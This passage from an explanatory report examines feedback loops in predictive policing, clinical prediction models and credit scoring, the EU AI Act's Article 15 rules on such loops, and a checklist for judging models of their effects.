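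The mix of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day, either across whole divisions (p = 0.70) or inside the boxes (p = 0.40). The total number of arrests in each division stayed about the same, but arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on the algorithm's days.

| Division | Arrests in boxes, analyst → algorithm | Reported crimes in boxes | Arrests per 100 crimes |
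|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 → 61 | 221 → 714 | 14.9 → 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 34 → 57 | 485 → 1,021 | 7.0 → 5.6 |
| Southwest | 102 → 208 | 993 → 1,937 | 10.3 → 10.7 |

The algorithm chose places with more crime, and arrests per crime did not rise significantly in any division, so the extra arrests are not evidence that officers treated people more harshly inside the algorithm's boxes.

The result on ethnicity is much more precise for whole divisions than for the boxes. In Southwest as a whole, Black people made up 66% of arrests on the analyst's days and 67% on the algorithm's. We calculate a 95% confidence interval of −2 to +3 percentage points for the difference. Inside Southwest's boxes, the shares were 70% and 76%, with an interval of −4 to +17 points, so the trial can't rule out a substantial change in who gets arrested there.

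The trial also can't show whether patrols would become more and more concentrated in one area over many years. The analyst's days and the algorithm's days alternated at random in the same divisions, so a crime recorded on one of the analyst's days could influence the algorithm's later maps. If the records gradually became distorted, both kinds of day would be affected, and comparing them could miss the distortion. The trial also lasted only 167 to 239 days per division, and any shift in patrols could be small over that time. In the earlier example, where police reset patrols every half-year, the split between two areas moved only from 60:40 to 64:36 in the first half-year.

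The choice of data matters too. In the model by Ensign and colleagues, using residents' reports weakened the feedback but did not remove it. Brantingham and colleagues limit their conclusion to systems that use such reports, and say that pessimism may be justified if police use arrests as the input. They also had no data on stops and searches that didn't lead to an arrest, and could not tell whether arrests were already biased under both methods.

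In the trial, crime fell by an estimated 7.4% with the algorithm's maps at the average amount of patrol time. This suggests that patrols can prevent crime, which the urn model leaves out. If they do, they also reduce future records from the places they visit, which works against the feedback. A trial to test for runaway feedback would have to use one method across whole areas for several years and record where officers went.

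### Accurate predictions that harm patients

Developers often monitor a deployed model by checking that its predictions are still accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a harmful model can pass this check. In the paper's example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, then treats only the patients with the best predictions, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the patients who benefit most.

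Suppose a hospital treats 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. In the slow-growing group, 80 survive with or without treatment. In the fast-growing group, 50 survive with treatment and 30 without it. A common measure of accuracy, the AUC, is the chance that the model ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, with ties counting as half. If the hospital starts using the model and stops treating fast-growing tumours, 20 more people die and the AUC rises from 0.66 to 0.75. The AUC rises because the hospital's decision has widened the gap in survival between the two groups.

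A model's accuracy can fall because its predictions helped prevent harm. If doctors start giving an effective drug to people with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, fewer of them have heart attacks, and the model looks worse at telling high-risk from low-risk patients.

Calibration, which means that predicted rates match actual ones, does not solve the problem. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicts that 50% of patients with fast-growing tumours will survive and only 30% do, so it would fail a calibration check. But it would also fail if a new treatment worked. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, using it made no difference to outcomes, either because nobody's treatment changed or because it changed only for patients whom the treatment doesn't affect. If the hospital retrains the radiotherapy model, the new version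 will correctly predict 30% survival and the hospital will keep withholding treatment. The harmful policy is then stable in the sense used earlier for performative models.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues' proofs about the AUC cover a simple case, with one yes/no feature and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one. The warning applies more widely, because accuracy measures don't include what would have happened under a different decision. They recommend giving the model to a random selection of caregivers and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. A bank could use its new classifier at randomly chosen branches and follow all applicants, including those it refuses, provided few of them switch branches.

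### What the models leave out

A model can pass all these checks and still be too narrow. In *Algorithmic Fairness and the Situated Dynamics of Justice*, Fazelpour, Lipton and Danks criticise fairness research that studies one decision-maker and one snapshot of data. They value models of change for exposing this problem, but quote a warning that most such models are "brittle to the specific modeling assumptions made". Drawing on a 2019 paper by Selbst and colleagues, they argue that developers tend to focus on values they can turn into a metric and neglect how an organisation defines the problem, measures it and uses the predictions.

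Lending models often leave out the bank's staff. In the South African experiment, branch managers made loans to only 53% of the applicants the computer had marked for approval. A simulation that treated every approval as a loan would have predicted almost twice as many loans. A policy that works well in a simulation, such as a separate threshold for each group, can also be illegal. And if a recession lowers an applicant's repayment probability from 0.82 to 0.77, lending to that applicant goes from being profitable to losing the bank £150 on average, regardless of what the bank did in earlier rounds.

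Deciding what to treat as fixed can also be a moral choice. Fazelpour and colleagues describe an employer in a racist society hiring for a job that involves dealing with customers. If the model treats the customers' racism as fixed, it may favour a less qualified candidate from the majority over a better one from a minority. Acting on the model's prediction about who will succeed in the job would help to preserve the injustice, even though the prediction could be correct.

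Schwöbel and Remmers defend this kind of modelling on the grounds that it makes decision-makers state their goals, how they measure them and what effects they expect. Other people can then dispute each of these. A static test also has a transition function, one in which decisions don't change anyone, but its users never have to write it down or defend it.

This is a good reason to prefer an explicit model to a static test, but it doesn't answer the whole criticism. Readers can see and challenge a default penalty of 150 points, but they may not notice that the model has no recessions. Modellers can also choose explicit assumptions to suit a conclusion. Fazelpour and colleagues cite the political theorist Jon Elster, who warned that people can search for a causal model that supports the policy they already want. Modellers can make this harder by choosing the ranges and rival formulas before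 they see any results, and by listing what they left out.

Fazelpour and colleagues suggest judging a policy partly by how well it works when conditions change. A bank might prefer a policy that somewhat reduces the gap between groups in most versions of the model over one that removes the gap in a single version but widens it in the others. They also think simple models can offer qualitative insights and show what to monitor after deployment, even if their exact forecasts are unreliable.

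### The EU rule on feedback loops

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, whose official text is on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, addresses feedback loops in high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after they go into use. Developers must remove, or at least minimise, the risk that outputs which may be biased influence the data the system later takes in. They must also take suitable measures against any such loop. One example is a policing system that learns from arrests made by the patrols it directs.

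This duty doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, sets a start date of 2 December 2027 for one group of high-risk systems. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains that this group includes systems for credit assessment and law enforcement. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems already in use by the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

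The sentence on feedback loops in Article 15 covers only systems that continue to learn. A bank that trains a classifier once and never updates it can still push people into a cycle of refusals. The article also doesn't specify whether a classifier that staff retrain once a year counts as continuing to learn.

Another part of the article requires all high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, point out that the Act doesn't define "lifecycle" or "consistent" performance. If regulators interpret consistency as steady accuracy, the radiotherapy model could meet the requirement even while causing patients' deaths.

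### A checklist for readers

- Which transition probabilities did the researchers measure, and which did they assume?
- Does the gap between groups stay the same when decisions have no effect on people?
- How widely did the researchers vary each assumption, and at what value does the conclusion change?
- Does the same policy still come out best under a rival formula for how people respond?
- Did the model predict a later period or a change of policy better than a forecast of no change?
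- Do the results include the size of the gap in every round, and what happened to people who were refused or stopped applying?
- Does the evidence from real use cover people's outcomes as well as accuracy, and does it last long enough for the feedback to appear?
- Could staff, other organisations, the law or the economy change the result?
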